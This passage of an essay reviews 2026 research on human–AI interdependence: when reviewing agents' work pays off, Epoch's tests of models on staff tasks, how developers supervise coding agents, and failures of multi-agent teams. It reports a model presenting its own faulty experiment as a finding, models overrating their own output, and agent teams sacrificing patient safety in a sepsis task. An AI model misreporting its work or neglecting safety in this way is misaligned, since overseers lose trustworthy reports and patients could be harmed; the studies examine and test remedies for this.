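Something like this has happened with charts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

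The formula omits several important factors. It treats *d* as fixed, but people are bad at watching for rare failures. If reviewers of the payment system catch only one failure in ten, a review at the 0.5% failure rate prevents $250 of losses on average and costs $400. The review is then no longer worth its cost, even though an uncaught failure would be just as expensive as before.

It also assumes that the employer knows *f*. Employers usually learn *f* by reviewing the work, so one who stops checking may not notice when a new version of the agent gets worse. Checking a random sample would help, and so would treating failures as connected, because a thousand copies of one agent can all make the same mistake on the same day. An employer may also leave harm to other people out of *L*.

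*L* can rise as *f* falls, because people give better agents bigger jobs. If an agent fails half as often but each failure causes twice the loss, review is worth the same as before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

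The formula doesn't require the reviewer to be a person. A second program could be much cheaper, and review would then continue without people.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch has tested how much of its own work AI can do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of tests in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the results against the standard it expects of its staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say that every piece of work would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it.

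In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

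In the November results reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six recent models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about letting them decide whether a job is finished.

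The test is closer to ordinary employment than the Remote Labor Index, because the models had to gather their own context. But Epoch can test only its own staff's work, and its staff decide what counts as good enough. No model passed any task, partly because Epoch had removed the basic chart task, which a model could usually do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks for that reason, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for AI.

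Most of the failures Epoch describes are cases of hard interdependence. GPT-6 Astra needed someone to notice the fault in its experiment because it couldn't detect it, but a better model might. So the results give the 2013 forecast some support for now, but they don't show that people will still be needed once models meet the standard. The cluttered chart is a less clear case, because the designer had presumably learned the organisation's taste by working there, and a folder of examples may not provide that kind of common ground.

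Results are more mixed in a simulated test of longer work. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), 18 models worked nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. Handling changing responsibilities is much of what Bradshaw and colleagues meant by adaptability. Most models did badly at it, but the best one did well enough that a general forecast about machines is hard to defend.

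### How people direct and check coding agents

Software developers are probably the best people to study for signs of remaining interdependence, because many already leave most of the work of writing code to agents. In the sessions Anthropic examined, Claude sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds of instructions, each followed by around ten actions from Claude.

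Subject knowledge made a difference. An instruction from someone Claude rated as an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in success verified by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for people rated intermediate or higher. Knowing how to code mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software engineers.

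This suggests that people contribute most by understanding what they want. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of a novice was that Claude often had to correct the person, and a session like that may also be going badly for other reasons. Anthropic also left out runs in which nobody took part, which made up a substantial share of use, so the study can't show how often people are unnecessary.

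Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. They were mostly correcting misunderstandings about the goal, much as the Basic Compact requires partners to do.

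Developers were less careful about approving an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords, than about reviewing its code. Such actions can do harm that never appears in the finished code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

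Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The illustration would predict the opposite, with the closest checking where a failure does the most harm. The formula may describe what employers should do more accurately than it describes what people do.

Wu and colleagues relied on developers' self-reports, and their sample doesn't represent developers in general. Still, the answers suggest that developers who use agents have work left to do. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. Observability is one of the three requirements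 of coactive design, and developers who could limit or undo an agent's actions would have much of what the critics call directability.

How much supervision people want varies from person to person. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave AI, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes an agent that adjusts its own autonomy, argues that developers often learn how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. A designer therefore can't determine the right amount of supervision from the task alone.

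### When the colleagues are also machines

An AI system that does a whole job may consist of many agents, which can fail to coordinate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. A team had a project manager, who divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average spending to $1,000 per patient or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and they had been told that a missed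 case would be fatal.

Teams usually sacrificed more patient safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Teams of more capable models were therefore not consistently safer or less safe.

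Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing cases, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. The gap fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried a fix. The researchers didn't control those behaviours directly, so this is an association, and it was much weaker for the recommender.

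They tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| Group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis job with two models, otherwise unreliable |
| A written safety specification for the whole system | Helped inconsistently |
| One programmer leads on safety and may change any part of the code | Often helped, but not with every model |
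| Safety lead and written specification together | Most reliable; closed the sepsis gap and most of the recommender gap |

The team's failure closely fits the critics' objection to function allocation. The manager had allocated every module, but nobody was assigned to check whether the whole was safe. No human was involved, and a single agent could have done all the work, so lack of ability didn't cause the failure. Dividing the work had created the need for coordination, just as getting a guide dog creates the need to direct it.

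The same result can also support the opposing view, because if dividing the job caused the trouble, an employer could often give the whole job to one agent. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the right one.

Sometimes a single agent isn't an option, because people have their own agents and all of them need the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated several such situations and compared the separate agents with one coordinator serving everyone. In one, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

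Larger groups also had more agents that did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in groups of four took some action, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead who ranked the jobs by value raised results above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen.

In another simulation, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't yet read the message when it ordered. Clark's ladder describes the same gap between sending a message and having someone attend to it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with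 46% of reruns without the rule.

More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could already share information through patient notes. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of the agents with messages from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. With Opus 5, most of the gain seems to have come from a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, which has more to do with taskwork than teamwork.

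Adding agents can also hurt performance when they all share one goal. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others, in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. They also cite a 2026 study by Xu and others, in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones. But large teams can be very effective when the work suits them. OpenAI used many agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

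### Has interdependence moved, or has the word stretched?

This evidence could mean that interdependence between people and machines moves to the start and end of the job. People shape the goal and later judge the result, and machines coordinate with each other in between. The coding studies fit this reading well, since people make most of the decisions about what to build and step in mainly when an agent has misunderstood them.

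A sceptic would say that the critics can keep their claim only by defining interdependence so broadly that placing an order counts, which would make a customer and a vending machine interdependent. A client who sends a brief on Monday and accepts the finished work on Friday has not taken part in joint activity as the critics define it, because neither party adjusts to the other along the way. Their relationship is closer to Thompson's sequential interdependence.

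The critics could make almost any machine look dependent by enlarging its task, which is the reverse of their complaint that engineers can make a machine look autonomous by shrinking it. An agent that can build a restaurant's website alone still needs someone to run the restaurant, and an agent that could run the restaurant would still need customers and a legal system. Nobody could refute a claim of interdependence that expands in this way or use it to guide a design.

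Each reading seems right about some jobs. A coding session with four rounds of instructions and corrections is joint activity even on a strict definition, but a one-off project done from a complete brief mostly isn't. The sceptic's strongest point is about responsibility. Who is responsible for a machine's work matters a great deal, but being responsible for the work doesn't make a person a participant in it.

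The view that interdependence moves to the edges would be in doubt if people came to make far fewer than 70% of the planning decisions and judged the results to be no worse. It would also be weaker if results no longer depended on how well people understood the task, or if teams of agents did just as well without a lead, a shared specification or a check for unread messages.

The sceptic's case would weaken if the critics' design advice still improved jobs that an agent could do alone. Researchers could test this by giving clients the same capable agent and randomly dividing them into two groups. One group could only send a brief and accept or reject the result. The other could also see the agent's plan, get a warning before the agent departed from it, and redirect the agent. If the clients with more control got work they valued more, by enough to justify the extra time they spent, interdependence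 would still have a specific, measurable meaning. If they didn't, a good brief and the right to send the work back would be enough, and coactive design would have little to add.
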